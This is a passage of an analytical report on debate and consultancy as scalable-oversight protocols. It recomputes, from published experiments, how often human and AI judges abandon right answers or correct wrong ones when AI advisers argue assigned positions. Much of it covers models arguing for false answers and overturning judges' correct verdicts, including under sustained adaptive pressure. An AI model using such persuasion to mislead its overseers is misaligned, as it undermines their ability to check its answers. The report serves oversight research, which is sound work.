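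Consultancy barely changed accuracy, which went from 61.4% to 60.0%. The published results also break accuracy down by whether the consultant was right and whether it agreed with the judge's first answer. The counts of flips in the table were calculated for this report from those percentages.

| Judge's first answer | Consultant | Sessions | Flips | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right, so agrees | 135 | 14 lost | 10% |
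| Right | Wrong, so disagrees | 140 | 71 lost | 51% |
| **All right answers** | | **275** | **85 lost** | **31%** |
| Wrong | Wrong, so agrees | 90 | 17 gained | 19% |
| Wrong | Right, so disagrees | 83 | 62 gained | 75% |
| **All wrong answers** | | **173** | **79 gained** | **46%** |

The net change of −1.3 points is a difference of six answers, but the judges changed 164.

The consultants must have caused most of the losses, although the totals look a lot like noise. A judge who starts at 61.4% accuracy and guesses again whenever they don't know the answer would lose 31% of their right answers and correct 50% of their wrong ones, so the totals alone don't rule out that the consultants had no effect. But a judge who is guessing would abandon right answers equally often whichever side the consultant took. These judges abandoned 10% of their right answers when a correct consultant agreed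 with them and 51% when a wrong one disagreed.

The breakdown also shows that judges switched to the consultant's side in 133 of the 223 sessions where the consultant disagreed with them, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggers resistance. Accuracy fell only from 62.8% to 58.7% because 71 of the switches were losses and 62 were gains.

### Debate on the same claims

Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. The published figures are detailed enough to split this change into gains and losses as well. The calculations are my own, except for the mainstream judges' loss shares, which the paper reports.

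| | Loss rate | Gain rate | Loss share | Gain share | Net change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, consultancy | 52 of 144 (36%) | 35 of 83 (42%) | 22.9% | 15.4% | −7.5 |
| Mainstream, debate | 20 of 149 (13%) | 36 of 83 (43%) | 8.6% | 15.5% | +6.9 |
| Sceptical, consultancy | 33 of 131 (25%) | 44 of 90 (49%) | 14.9% | 19.9% | +5.0 |
| Sceptical, debate | 23 of 134 (17%) | 38 of 82 (46%) | 10.6% | 17.6% | +6.9 |
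| All, consultancy | 85 of 275 (31%) | 79 of 173 (46%) | 19.0% | 17.6% | −1.3 |
| All, debate | 43 of 283 (15%) | 74 of 165 (45%) | 9.6% | 16.5% | +6.9 |

For mainstream judges, the net change was 14.4 points better under debate than under consultancy. Fewer losses account for 14.3 of those points, and more gains account for the other 0.1. Across all judges, debate produced slightly fewer gains than consultancy, so its whole advantage came from fewer losses.

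The difference in losses was statistically significant for mainstream judges (p < 0.01). The difference was in the same direction for sceptics, but their overall pattern of flips did not differ significantly between the protocols (p = 0.39). The groups differed mainly in how they responded when a wrong consultant disputed their right answer. Mainstream judges gave up 46 of 76 such answers (61%), and sceptics gave up 25 of 64 (39%).

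Rahman and colleagues compare judges' accuracy after the two protocols and report an overall advantage of 10 points for debate. Judges in the debate sessions were already 1.8 points more accurate before they heard any arguments, so the difference in net change is 8.3 points.

The paper also breaks down the loss and gain rates, which it calls "harmful" and "beneficial" update rates, by the judge's initial confidence. The counts below are this report's own calculations, and they reproduce every published rate and each group's final accuracy.

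| Initial confidence | Lost, consultancy | Lost, debate | Gained, consultancy | Gained, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 11 of 27 (41%) | 4 of 34 (12%) | 15 of 28 (54%) | 16 of 26 (62%) |
| Moderate (40–70) | 31 of 87 (36%) | 18 of 89 (20%) | 33 of 71 (46%) | 35 of 70 (50%) |
| Strong (70–100) | 43 of 161 (27%) | 21 of 160 (13%) | 31 of 74 (42%) | 23 of 69 (33%) |

Debate had a significantly lower loss rate than consultancy at all three levels of confidence, while the differences in gains were not significant at any level. Of consultancy's 42 extra losses, 22 were on answers in which the judge had strong confidence. This suggests that the extra losses were not only lucky guesses being reversed, since those should be concentrated among judges with low confidence. Consultancy may be better at correcting firmly held errors (42% against 33%), but that difference could easily be due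 to chance (p = 0.29).

### Claims about science and technology

In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, each person judged only one item, so nothing could carry over between sessions. The judge first chose between the two statements in one of the true-and-false pairs described earlier. They then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned one copy acting as a consultant, and chose again. The rates and break-even accuracies are this report's own calculations.

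| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | 80 | 92 |
| Accuracy before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Accuracy after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Loss share | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| Gain share | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Loss rate | 18 of 41 (44%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Gain rate | 16 of 39 (41%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Break-even accuracy | 48% | 77% |

Carro and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether gains and losses were equally common within each protocol. After correction for multiple comparisons, gains significantly outnumbered losses under debate (p = 0.028) but not under consultancy (p = 1.0). This test doesn't compare losses between the protocols. Fisher's exact test on the losses, 18 of 41 under consultancy and 4 of 38 under debate, gives a p-value of about 0.001 (own calculation), so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The samples are small, so the loss rates are imprecise, with 95% intervals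 of roughly 30–59% for consultancy and 4–24% for debate.

The debate group started ten points lower, which made its net change larger. If it had started at 51.3% with the same gain and loss rates, debate would have added 11.8 points instead of 16.3 (own calculation). The different starting points also partly explain why the gain shares were nearly identical, since consultancy had a slightly higher gain rate.

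Two more groups of people went through the same debate step before joining a group discussion, so their results serve as a replication. Among the 127 people who later talked to other people, debate overturned 7 of 66 right answers and corrected 21 of 61 wrong ones. Among the 105 who later talked to two AI models, it overturned 14 of 53 right answers and corrected 18 of 52 wrong ones. The gain rate was about 35% in all three groups, but the loss rate was 11% in two of them and 26% in the third. Pooling the groups gives a loss rate of 16% (25 of 157), which is probably a better estimate than the 11% from the main comparison. The pooled rate is close to the 15% on COVID-19 claims and far below consultancy's 44%.

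### Why the gains came out level

A debate always includes an adviser who argues against the judge's first answer. In assigned consultancy that happens only about half the time. The COVID-19 data make it possible to compare what happens when an adviser does challenge the judge:

| Judge's first answer | Challenged by a consultant, nobody defending it | Challenged in a debate, another adviser defending it |
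|---|---|---|
| Right | 51% abandoned | 15% abandoned |
| Wrong | 75% abandoned | 45% abandoned |

Having a defender made judges less likely to abandon right answers, but also less likely to correct wrong ones. It protected right answers more. In debate, judges abandoned wrong answers three times as often as right ones, compared with one and a half times as often when a consultant challenged them.

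Debate's challenges to wrong answers succeeded less often than the consultants' did, but debate challenged all 165 wrong answers while the consultants challenged only 83 of 173, so the two produced about the same number of gains. This similarity depends on the experimenters' decision to make consultants wrong half the time. A consultant who was usually right would challenge more of the judge's wrong answers and fewer of the right ones, and debate might then produce fewer gains than consultancy as well as fewer losses.

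### Other explanations for the lower losses

In the COVID-19 study, debate always came after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues chose 51 of the 68 consultancy judges for the debate phase, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were a selected group with some practice. Selecting more consistent judges doesn't explain the result by itself, because they should have changed fewer answers in both directions, and the gain rate didn't fall along with the loss rate. But careful judges may also be better at telling good arguments from bad ones, which could lower losses without lowering gains. The design can't separate this from the effect of debate.

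The significance tests in that study also somewhat overstate the strength of the evidence. The test on mainstream judges' losses treats all sessions as independent, although each judge contributed about seven consultancy sessions or nine debates. A few easily persuaded judges could have caused many of the losses.

Carro and colleagues avoided both problems by using different people for each protocol and one item per person. But their consultancy judges held a conversation, while their debate judges read a finished transcript. If conversation is more persuasive than reading, some of the extra losses come from the format and not from the missing second adviser. This is less of a worry because Khan and colleagues found little difference between interactive and static consultancy in their experiments. Carro's consultancy judges also earned less, about £11.50 an hour compared with £17 for debate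 judges, and may have put in less effort.

Neither study has a repeat baseline, but each has a rough substitute. In the COVID-19 study, judges abandoned 10% of their right answers even when the consultant was defending those answers. In the science study, judges in the two discussion groups answered a third time after discussion and abandoned 13 of the 137 right answers they had given after the debate, or 9% (own calculation). The discussions could have changed some minds, but people's first answers may also have been shakier than their answers after the debate, when they were more confident.

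If the noise rate is roughly 10%, more than half of debate's losses might have happened anyway. Losses under consultancy are much too frequent for noise to explain.

The material is also narrow, covering one set of claims about a pandemic and ten topics in science and technology. No domain expert checked the statements that Carro and colleagues wrote, so some of the answer labels may be wrong.

### Human studies that point the other way

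When a consultant disagreed with a judge about a COVID-19 claim, the consultant persuaded the judge 75% of the time if the consultant was right and 51% of the time if the consultant was wrong, which suggests that the truth is easier to argue for. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) found no such advantage. Its 123 participants answered 30 questions on physics, logic, probability and facts, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which was told to argue for an assigned answer. On the last question, the model always disagreed with the participant. It persuaded participants 76% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 82% of the time when arguing for the wrong one, and the difference was not significant.

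The choice of question probably explains much of the contrast. Jones and colleagues used a question on which the participant had little confidence (21% on average), so most people had little reason to defend their first answer. On the first question, where participants were very confident, the model won 81% of the time with the truth and 61% with a falsehood. That gap resembles the COVID-19 result, although it isn't significant either (p = 0.083). The experiment had no debate condition, so it doesn't contradict debate's advantage, but it shows that a single adviser can overturn an unsure judge's right answers far more than 51% of the time.

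Knowing the model's track record helped participants less than one might hope. Some had just seen the model argue for the wrong answer four times in a row, with the correct answer revealed each time. It still persuaded them 61% of the time on the last question.

Other experiments used advisers that were right more often than not, so they test the level gains, the half of the pattern that looks most fragile. Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. Everyone could question an AI model that had answered three of the four correctly when asked directly. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both answers, which amounts to a one-round debate. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the two groups' improvements in accuracy did not differ significantly. Reading both sides made people more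 accurate where the model's own answer was wrong (p < 0.001), and Recchia and colleagues found no matching loss of accuracy where it was right. This fits the two main experiments, although the comparison was exploratory and the published accuracies don't separate right answers kept from wrong answers corrected.

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) reports a fact-checking experiment that compared an AI explanation of one verdict with a pair of explanations, one for each side. Showing both sides raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% when the single explanation was wrong, but lowered it when the single explanation was right. People who saw both sides were no more accurate than people who read only the retrieved passages.

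The clearest evidence against level gains comes from Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*. At Google DeepMind, they asked people to check sentences written by an AI model, with help from a fact-checking assistant. The main analysis covers 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right only about 60% of the time. A separate group of about 70 people tried each form of help:

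- **One full report**, with evidence, reasoning and a verdict, made people more accurate when the assistant was right (86%, against 71% unassisted) and significantly less accurate when it was wrong.
- **Two opposing reports**, as in a one-round debate, had no significant effect in either case.
- **Search results and quoted evidence alone** helped when the assistant was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

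Debate removed the harm from a single wrong report but also the benefit of a single right one, and people did significantly worse with debate than with the evidence alone. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the opposing reports. Each form of help had its own group of people, so gains and losses could also have cancelled out in the unchanged averages.

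## What happens to AI judges?

Carro and colleagues also gave AI models the task they had set for people, again with Claude Opus 4.5 as the adviser. Each of the 100 pairs of statements had two debates, the second with the sides in reverse order, so each judge made just under 200 decisions per protocol.

Before any arguments, five commercial models acting as judges picked the true statement between 84% and 93% of the time, compared with 41% for the people who judged debates. The true statements were probably in the models' training data.

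### Judges with their own beliefs

The published percentages convert exactly into counts. The counts, rates and break-even accuracies in the table are this report's own calculations.

| Judge and protocol | Before | After | Lost | Gained | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% | 76.6% | 22 of 162 (14%) | 7 of 30 (23%) | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% | 17 of 162 (10%) | 5 of 28 (18%) | 63% |
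| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% | 90.4% | 2 of 168 (1%) | 13 of 30 (43%) | 97% |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.8% | 11 of 171 (6%) | 8 of 27 (30%) | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | 11 of 180 (6%) | 10 of 16 (63%) | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0 of 184 (0%) | 6 of 14 (43%) | 100% |

After correction for multiple comparisons, only GPT-5.2's improvement (p = 0.044) and Claude's decline under consultancy (p = 0.041) were significant. Claude's decline under debate was close to significant (p = 0.068). These results are a little less certain than they look. Every pair of statements counts twice, so GPT-5.2's 15 changed answers could come from as few as eight pairs.

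Without debate, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored within half a point of each other. Debate raised GPT-5.2's score and lowered Claude's, and most of that difference comes from losses. Claude changed 17 right answers to wrong ones and GPT-5.2 changed 2, while GPT-5.2 corrected only 8 more wrong answers than Claude did.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score barely changed. It corrected 10 of its 16 wrong answers, the highest gain rate in the table, but it had so many right answers to begin with that losing 11 of them (6%) cancelled the gains. However, an inconsistent judge would also produce losses and gains like these with no help at all, and the same is true of GPT-4o's 11 losses and 8 gains. In tests by Norman and colleagues, about 5% of an average model judge's verdicts differed from its own majority verdict, and flips at that rate would be enough to explain both results. Noise is a poor explanation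 for GPT-5.2's 2 losses and 13 gains, or for Claude's 17 losses and 5 gains, because it should produce about as many losses as gains.

The paper's title contrasts people, who correct their judgments through debate, with weaker AI models, which do not. For Claude, much of this contrast comes from its higher starting accuracy. Its loss rate under debate was almost the same as the 11% in the main human comparison. If the human judges had started at Claude's 85.3% accuracy and kept their own gain and loss rates, debate would have lowered their accuracy by 3.8 points. If Claude had started at the human judges' 41.3% and kept its own rates, debate would have raised its accuracy by 6.1 points (own calculations). These estimates are rough because the rates would probably change with the starting accuracy, but they suggest that people and Claude differ less in how they respond to a debate than the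 before-and-after scores imply.

People and Claude differ mainly under consultancy, where a single consultant talked people out of 44% of their right answers and Claude out of only 14%. That left much less for debate to improve on with Claude as the judge. Claude had 22 losses under consultancy and 17 under debate, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Judges with an assigned belief

A judge that starts at 85% accuracy has few wrong answers to correct. Carro and colleagues got a more even mix of right and wrong initial answers by using the system prompt to give the judge a general belief about each topic, true in half of the runs and false in the other half. With consultancy, Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy fell slightly, from 51.5% to 48%. Its accuracy fell from 92% to 75% when the belief was true, and rose from 11% to 21% when the belief was false.

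The change for each group is still gains minus losses. The paper's appendix lists the gains and losses separately (the counts and rates are again calculated from its percentages).

| Belief | Protocol | Before | After | Lost | Gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Consultancy | 92.0% | 75.0% | 41 of 184 (22%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| False | Consultancy | 11.0% | 21.0% | 16 of 22 (73%) | 36 of 178 (20%) |
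| True | Debate | 91.4% | 93.4% | 8 of 181 (4%) | 12 of 17 (71%) |
| False | Debate | 13.1% | 8.1% | 23 of 26 (88%) | 13 of 172 (8%) |

Under consultancy, the changes in group averages add up to 34 answers lost and 20 gained. The actual totals were 57 and 43, so the averages leave out nearly half of the 100 flips.

With the two groups combined, the loss rate was 28% under consultancy and 15% under debate. Debate roughly halved the losses, as it did with people on COVID-19 claims, but unlike with people, it also cut the gain rate, from 22% to 13%. Claude changed its answer less often after a debate than after a consultancy, and when it did, it mostly moved towards the belief in its prompt.

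The 88% loss rate rests on only 26 answers and may not show that debate did much harm. Suppose a judge assigned a false belief had the same 13% chance on every item of slipping out of character and answering correctly. Asked again with no debate, it would get wrong about 87% of the questions it had first got right. The researchers ran Claude at temperature zero, which makes such random slips less likely, but only a repeat baseline could rule them out. The prompt also told the judge both to answer from its assigned perspective and to revise that perspective if the arguments were strong enough. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes may reflect how a model balances these instructions.

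Other models show how much an average over both groups can hide. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 51.5% to 52.5% after debate, with 32 gains and 28 losses. All the losses were among judges with a false belief, and 26 of the gains were among judges with a true one. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved by almost 10 points. With a false belief, it lost all seven of its right answers but corrected 40 wrong ones.

These experiments also suggest that a confidence filter may be a poor way to prevent losses. In the runs with several judges, those with a true belief were usually more confident when they were right, while those with a false belief were usually more confident when they were wrong. For the judges with a false belief, who most needed correcting, a rule that kept confident answers and sent the rest to debate would mostly keep errors.

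### Small models and the order of the arguments

Three small open models did worse after a debate even without an assigned belief. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74.4% to 62.8%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68.2% to 58.6% and Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%, though only Gemma's fall was statistically significant. For these models, the paper reports accuracy before and after the debate but not which individual answers changed, so the losses can only be given as a range. Gemma went from right to wrong on between 24.8% and 52.5% of all items, so it abandoned at least a third of its right answers (own calculation).

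The order of the arguments explains a large part of this. After the debate, Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the argument for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. For Llama, the figures were 83.3% and 42.4%. A judge that ignored what the debaters wrote and always sided with whoever spoke first would score 100% and 0%, and both models were part of the way towards that pattern. Order had no significant effect on Claude Sonnet 4.

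Splitting the results by order also raises the minimum estimate of Llama's loss share, which was 11.6% from the pooled averages. With the true side first, accuracy rose, so there may have been no losses. With the true side second, accuracy fell by 32 points. Averaging the two orders gives a loss share of at least 16%, or more than a fifth of the questions Llama got right alone (own calculation, assuming the same unassisted accuracy in both orders). These losses are real, but better arguments wouldn't necessarily prevent them. Showing each debate in both orders, and distrusting any verdict that changes with the order, would at least expose many of them.

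### Judges under pressure

*Jagged Judges* tested nine AI models with challenges that always argued against their verdicts, whereas a debate would also give a judge reasons to keep its answer. The models first gave verdicts on 14 tasks, such as deciding whether a response was safe or whether an AI had written a text. The challenges that followed ranged from mild doubt to a claimed consensus of reviewers, and in the hardest test another AI model adapted its arguments over ten turns. This setup resembles having a consultant who always disagrees with the judge.

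Repeating the question, adding irrelevant text or reordering the arguments changed 2% to 9% of the models' verdicts. The effect of a single challenge varied widely between models. On average, it changed 32% of GPT-5's verdicts, compared with about 5% for the harmless variations. It changed 7% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, barely more than the harmless variations did.

Ten turns of pressure changed more verdicts, though how many depended heavily on the task. Averaged over the nine judges, repeating a counterargument changed 2% to 44% of verdicts, and repeating the claimed consensus changed 19% to 71%. The adaptive persuader changed 62% to 91%, counting a verdict as changed if any of three persuader models succeeded. Across all the tasks, adaptive persuasion had changed about half of the verdicts by the tenth turn.

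The items were deliberately difficult, which inflates some of these rates. On an ordinary sample from one of the safety datasets, the scripted challenges changed 12% to 20% of two-way verdicts, compared with 18% to 29% on the difficult sample. The adaptive persuader changed about 70% on both.

### Did the pressure favour errors?

Five of the six datasets have answer labels, so the researchers could classify each flip in those five as correcting a wrong verdict or corrupting a right one. Corrupting flips made up 56% to 63% of the total under the scripted challenges and 70% under the adaptive persuader. *Jagged Judges* concludes that the models' tendency to give in outweighs any accurate reassessment.

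The figures do show that pressure made the judges less accurate overall, since more than half of the flips went the wrong way. They don't show that the judges gave up right verdicts more easily than wrong ones. A judge that is usually right has more right verdicts to lose. In the notation used earlier, the corrupting share of the flips on a two-way verdict is

a·l / (a·l + (1 − a)·g)

If the judge flips without regard to correctness, l equals g and the corrupting share is simply a, the judge's starting accuracy. So a corrupting share of 60% has three possible readings:

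- For a judge that starts at 60%, flips are unrelated to correctness.
- If the judge starts at 75%, it abandons wrong verdicts twice as readily as right ones, even though its accuracy still falls.
- A judge that starts at 50% abandons right verdicts one and a half times as readily as wrong ones, so the pressure really does favour errors.

The right baseline is therefore the judge's starting accuracy on the same items, not 50%. Because the items in *Jagged Judges* are difficult, a starting accuracy around 60% is quite possible. If it was higher, the result would be mild evidence that the judges could tell good challenges from bad ones.

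For the debates judged without an assigned belief, the comparison is possible.

| Judge, debate | Flips that were corrupting | Starting accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17 of 22 (77%) | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2 of 15 (13%) | 85% |
| GPT-4o | 11 of 19 (58%) | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 21 (52%) | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 6 (0%) | 93% |

In every row the corrupting share is below the starting accuracy, so all five models changed wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones. Claude's difference is small enough to be chance. The other four differences are too large for that, but they don't prove that the models followed the better argument. If a judge guesses on some items and answers others reliably, its wrong answers are less stable than its right ones, and random changes will produce a corrupting share of 50% whatever the starting accuracy. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro are both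 close to 50%. Only GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash are well below both 50% and their starting accuracy, and Gemini 3 Flash changed only six answers.

### Judges who confer

Groups of judges can also talk each other out of right answers. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested how well small models (at most 14 billion parameters) mark other models' solutions. The judges could see the reference answer, which should make a right verdict fairly easy to defend. In the debate condition, three judges gave separate verdicts and then criticised each other's reasoning for up to five rounds.

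The best debating group, three copies of Qwen3-4B, got 87.0% of verdicts right, compared with 87.8% for one copy alone. When the copies disagreed at the start, wrong reasoning from the others swayed a correct copy in 35% to 40% of cases. Accuracy fell by only 0.8 percentage points overall, so either disagreements were rare or wrong copies often switched to the right verdict too.

Groups of different models seemed to do worse. One trio scored 84.5%, 3.3 points below its strongest member. Laddha and colleagues attribute this to weaker judges persuading stronger ones. But the three members averaged 83.6% when working alone (own calculation), slightly below the group's score. Comparing a group only with its best member mixes the effect of the discussion with that of letting weaker judges vote. The group's majority vote before the discussion would be a fairer baseline.

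Carro and colleagues avoided that problem by recording each judge's answer before and after a discussion. Panels of seven judges with assigned beliefs read a debate and then discussed it. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, discussion overturned 13% of their right answers and corrected 7% of their wrong ones. When the panels mixed different models and personas, it overturned 9% and corrected 27% (own calculations). Because the mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, we can't tell which made the difference.

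Requiring consensus made the panels less accurate. Among three-judge panels of Claude copies in which two had a true belief, 174 of 188 had a correct majority after the debate. Once the panels had to reach a consensus, 20 of those 174 ended up wrong, and none of the other 14 was corrected. Some of the 20 may have failed to agree, which counted as a wrong answer. Judges seem to have switched more because they were outnumbered than because they were wrong. When consensus was required, judges in the minority switched 54% of the time, compared with 5% for judges in the majority.

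Judges can abandon right verdicts even without an adviser. Laddha and colleagues had each judge mark solutions once with a one-word verdict and once after reasoning at length. On modified school arithmetic problems, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 91.6% when it reasoned, so it must have abandoned at least 6% of its right verdicts. On a test of identifying what a pronoun refers to, its accuracy rose from 71.4% to 94.6%, so it must have corrected at least 81% of its wrong ones (own calculations). The two prompts differed slightly, since the one for quick verdicts told the judge to look only at the final answer. The researchers found that another model with a similar fall tended to follow a solution's plausible steps to its wrong conclusion when it reasoned longer. This is another reason to give a judge the same chance to reason with and without an adviser.

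### Do stronger judges benefit less?

With fixed gain and loss rates, a protocol's benefit shrinks steadily as the judge's unassisted accuracy rises. The AI judges in Carro and colleagues' experiments don't fit this pattern. The three small models had the lowest unassisted accuracy, at 68% to 74%, and debate lowered it by 10 to 25 points. The five commercial models were at least 85% accurate unassisted, and debate's effect on them ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 6.

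This is because the small models lost at least 14% of their right answers, and Gemma at least 34%, while no commercial model lost more than about 10%. Stronger judges had more right answers to lose but generally lost a smaller share of them. The 2024 tests by Kenton and colleagues showed no steady decline either, since on text tasks without hidden information, debate hurt both the weakest and the strongest judge.

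Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debater is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to Claude Opus 4.5 to learn much from it, and the small models may be too weak to evaluate Opus's arguments. They call this explanation tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly. It also doesn't fit their human results well, since people presumably had the largest gap but benefited most.

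A judge's strength relative to its adviser may matter more than its accuracy alone. That would fit Elasky and colleagues' finding that debate helped only where the critic was the better grader.

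## How much depends on whether the adviser is right?

In assigned consultancy, the experimenter decides how often the adviser is right, usually half the time. A real adviser would probably be right more often. That would change a protocol's gains and losses even if judges responded to each argument in the same way.

To see by how much, divide the items a second time, by whether the adviser is right. Let r be the adviser's accuracy on known items and s its accuracy on unknown items. The loss and gain rates are then weighted averages:

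l = r·l(right) + (1 − r)·l(wrong)

g = s·g(right) + (1 − s)·g(wrong)

Here l(right) is the loss rate on known items where the adviser is right, and the other three terms are defined the same way. The two accuracies need separate symbols because an adviser may be right more often on items the judge already knows than on items where the judge needs help. The division works for consultancy and single critics. In a two-sided debate, one adviser is always right and the other always wrong, so there is nothing to average.

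### A more accurate consultant

The COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues provides all four rates. When the consultant was right, judges abandoned 10% of their right answers and corrected 75% of their wrong ones. When the consultant was wrong, they abandoned 51% of their right answers and corrected 19% of their wrong ones. The consultants were right in 49% of the sessions, and the net change was −1.3 points.

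The table varies only how often the consultant is right, keeping the four rates and the judges' starting accuracy of 61.4% fixed. All the figures are this report's own calculations.

| Consultant right on | Loss rate | Gain rate | Net change (points) | Judge's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of items | 31% | 47% | −0.7 | 61% |
| 65% | 24% | 55% | +6.3 | 68% |
| 80% | 18% | 64% | +13.2 | 75% |
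| 95% | 12% | 72% | +20.2 | 82% |

If consultants had been right on 80% of items, consultancy would have raised accuracy by about 13 points, nearly twice the 6.9 points that debate added. Judges with mainstream views would have gone from a loss of 7.5 points to a gain of about 11, and sceptics' gain would have risen from 5 points to about 15. The finding that consultancy doesn't help is therefore largely due to assigning consultants the right answer only half the time.

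The judges in this calculation lose fewer right answers only because they meet fewer wrong consultants. When a wrong consultant disputes a right answer, they still give it up half the time. Debate's loss rate on the same claims was 15%, and a consultant would have to be right about 88% of the time to match that. Once the consultant is right more than about 70% of the time, the judges would also do worse than someone who copied its answers without reading the arguments.

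Which items the consultant gets wrong hardly affects the net change here, but it does affect the split between gains and losses. Two consultants can both be right on 80% of all items, with the first right on 90% of the known items and 64% of the unknown ones, and the second on 70% and 96%. Their net changes are similar, at 12 and 14 points, but the first has a loss rate of 14% and a gain rate of 55%, while the second has 22% and 72%.

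All of this assumes that judges would respond to each argument as they did in the experiment, and there are two reasons to doubt that. Judges who learn that a consultant is usually right may check its arguments less, which would raise both l(wrong) and g(right). The wrong arguments would also be different, because an assigned consultant often has to defend an answer it would never have chosen. A consultant that picks its own side is wrong mainly when the false answer looks true to it, and those mistakes may be harder for a judge to spot.

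### Answer if you know, otherwise defer

A judge can do well with a good adviser without evaluating any arguments. Recchia and colleagues describe a strategy in which the judge answers the questions they know and accepts the model's answer on the rest. A judge who can tell which is which loses nothing on known items. On unknown items the judge is right exactly when the adviser is, so the gain rate equals s, and the assisted accuracy is

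b = a + (1 − a)s

The adviser's accuracy is a·r + (1 − a)s, so the assisted judge beats the adviser by a(1 − r), the share of items that the judge knows and the adviser gets wrong. For example, if a judge knows 60% of the answers and an adviser is right on 75% of items, whether or not the judge knows them, they would reach 90% together.

That would look like excellent oversight, with a gain rate of 75% and no losses, but the judge has accepted all of the adviser's mistakes on the unknown items. A high gain rate shows that the adviser was right and that the judge listened, but not that the judge can catch an error. The advantage over the adviser also shrinks as advisers improve, because a(1 − r) is zero once the adviser knows everything the judge knows.

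Real judges can't separate their right answers from their wrong ones so cleanly. If the judge with 60% accuracy knows only 20% of the answers to two-option questions and guesses the rest, deferring on the guesses gives 80% accuracy instead of 90%. The gain rate is still 75%, but out of every 100 questions, the judge now loses 10 of the 60 it gets right alone, all of them lucky guesses, for a loss rate of 17%.

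Recchia and colleagues suspect that this strategy explains part of an influential early result. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model alone, and suggested that cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues reexamined the transcripts for 399 MMLU questions. People sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up right and 5.6 when they ended up wrong (p = 0.013), and they did best on questions where they sent none, which is the opposite of what successful cross-examination should produce. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern.

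This is suggestive, but people also ask more about questions they find hard, so long conversations would go with wrong answers even if the questioning helped. The strategy can't be the full explanation either. The other half of the original experiment used stories too long for people to read in the time they had, so they rarely knew an answer themselves. Conversation length was unrelated to accuracy there, and people with the model were still more accurate than the model alone.

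A more telling test is whether help makes judges more accurate when the adviser is wrong. Deferring to the adviser can't do that, since at best it leaves their accuracy on those questions unchanged. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that, in research on AI advice, a team's accuracy can rise because people accept more of the right advice or because they have become better at telling right from wrong. In its experiment, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from an AI system that combined photos and technical specifications. Showing people that the two sources agreed made them follow more of both the right and the wrong advice, although the system was right 75% of the time whether or not the sources agreed.

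The COVID-19 results look weaker by this test as evidence that the truth is easier to argue for. Judges gave up 75% of their wrong answers when a consultant disputed them, against 51% of their right answers, but they may have held on to more of the right answers because they knew some of them. With 61.4% accuracy on two-option questions, about 63% of the right answers could have been lucky guesses. If judges kept the answers they knew and gave up three quarters of their guesses, without weighing any arguments, they would have abandoned about 47% of the right answers that a consultant disputed (own calculation). The actual figure was 51%. The estimate ignores false beliefs, which some of these judges certainly had, but it shows that the gap could arise without any skill at judging arguments.

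### People who could not beat the model

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with questions chosen so that people would seldom know the answer. The first is the one in which 192 people questioned an AI model about law, medicine and Lojban. People alone were right 55% of the time and the model alone 75%. People who questioned the model were right 69% of the time, significantly less often than the model alone (p = 0.003). Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly below the model's score.

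Gains and losses can also be measured against the model's own answers. People ended up right on 72 (38%) of the 192 questions the model had got wrong, and wrong on roughly 103 of the 576 it had got right (own calculation). Overruling the model therefore lost more right answers than it gained.

Recchia and colleagues read the conversations behind the 72 corrections. In 40 of them, about a fifth of the model's errors, people caught the mistake by drawing contradictions out of the model, piecing together the answer from what it told them, or both. In another 20, the model gave the right answer during the conversation, although it had been wrong when asked beforehand. The remaining 12 had other explanations, such as people who apparently clicked the wrong option or learned nothing useful. The 20 cases show that an experimenter should classify an adviser as right or wrong by what it told the judge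 rather than by its earlier answer.

The main study gave people much more time and better tools. For each of 48 two-option questions, 106 freelancers gave a first probability, read an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time", and its actual accuracy was again 75%. Half of them also received six research questions from the model to help them check its answer.

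The research questions didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time and people without them 74% (p = 0.19), and neither group did better than copying the model would have. Domain experts reviewed the 12 questions the model got wrong and thought only 39% of its research suggestions for those questions were likely to point a layperson in the right direction.

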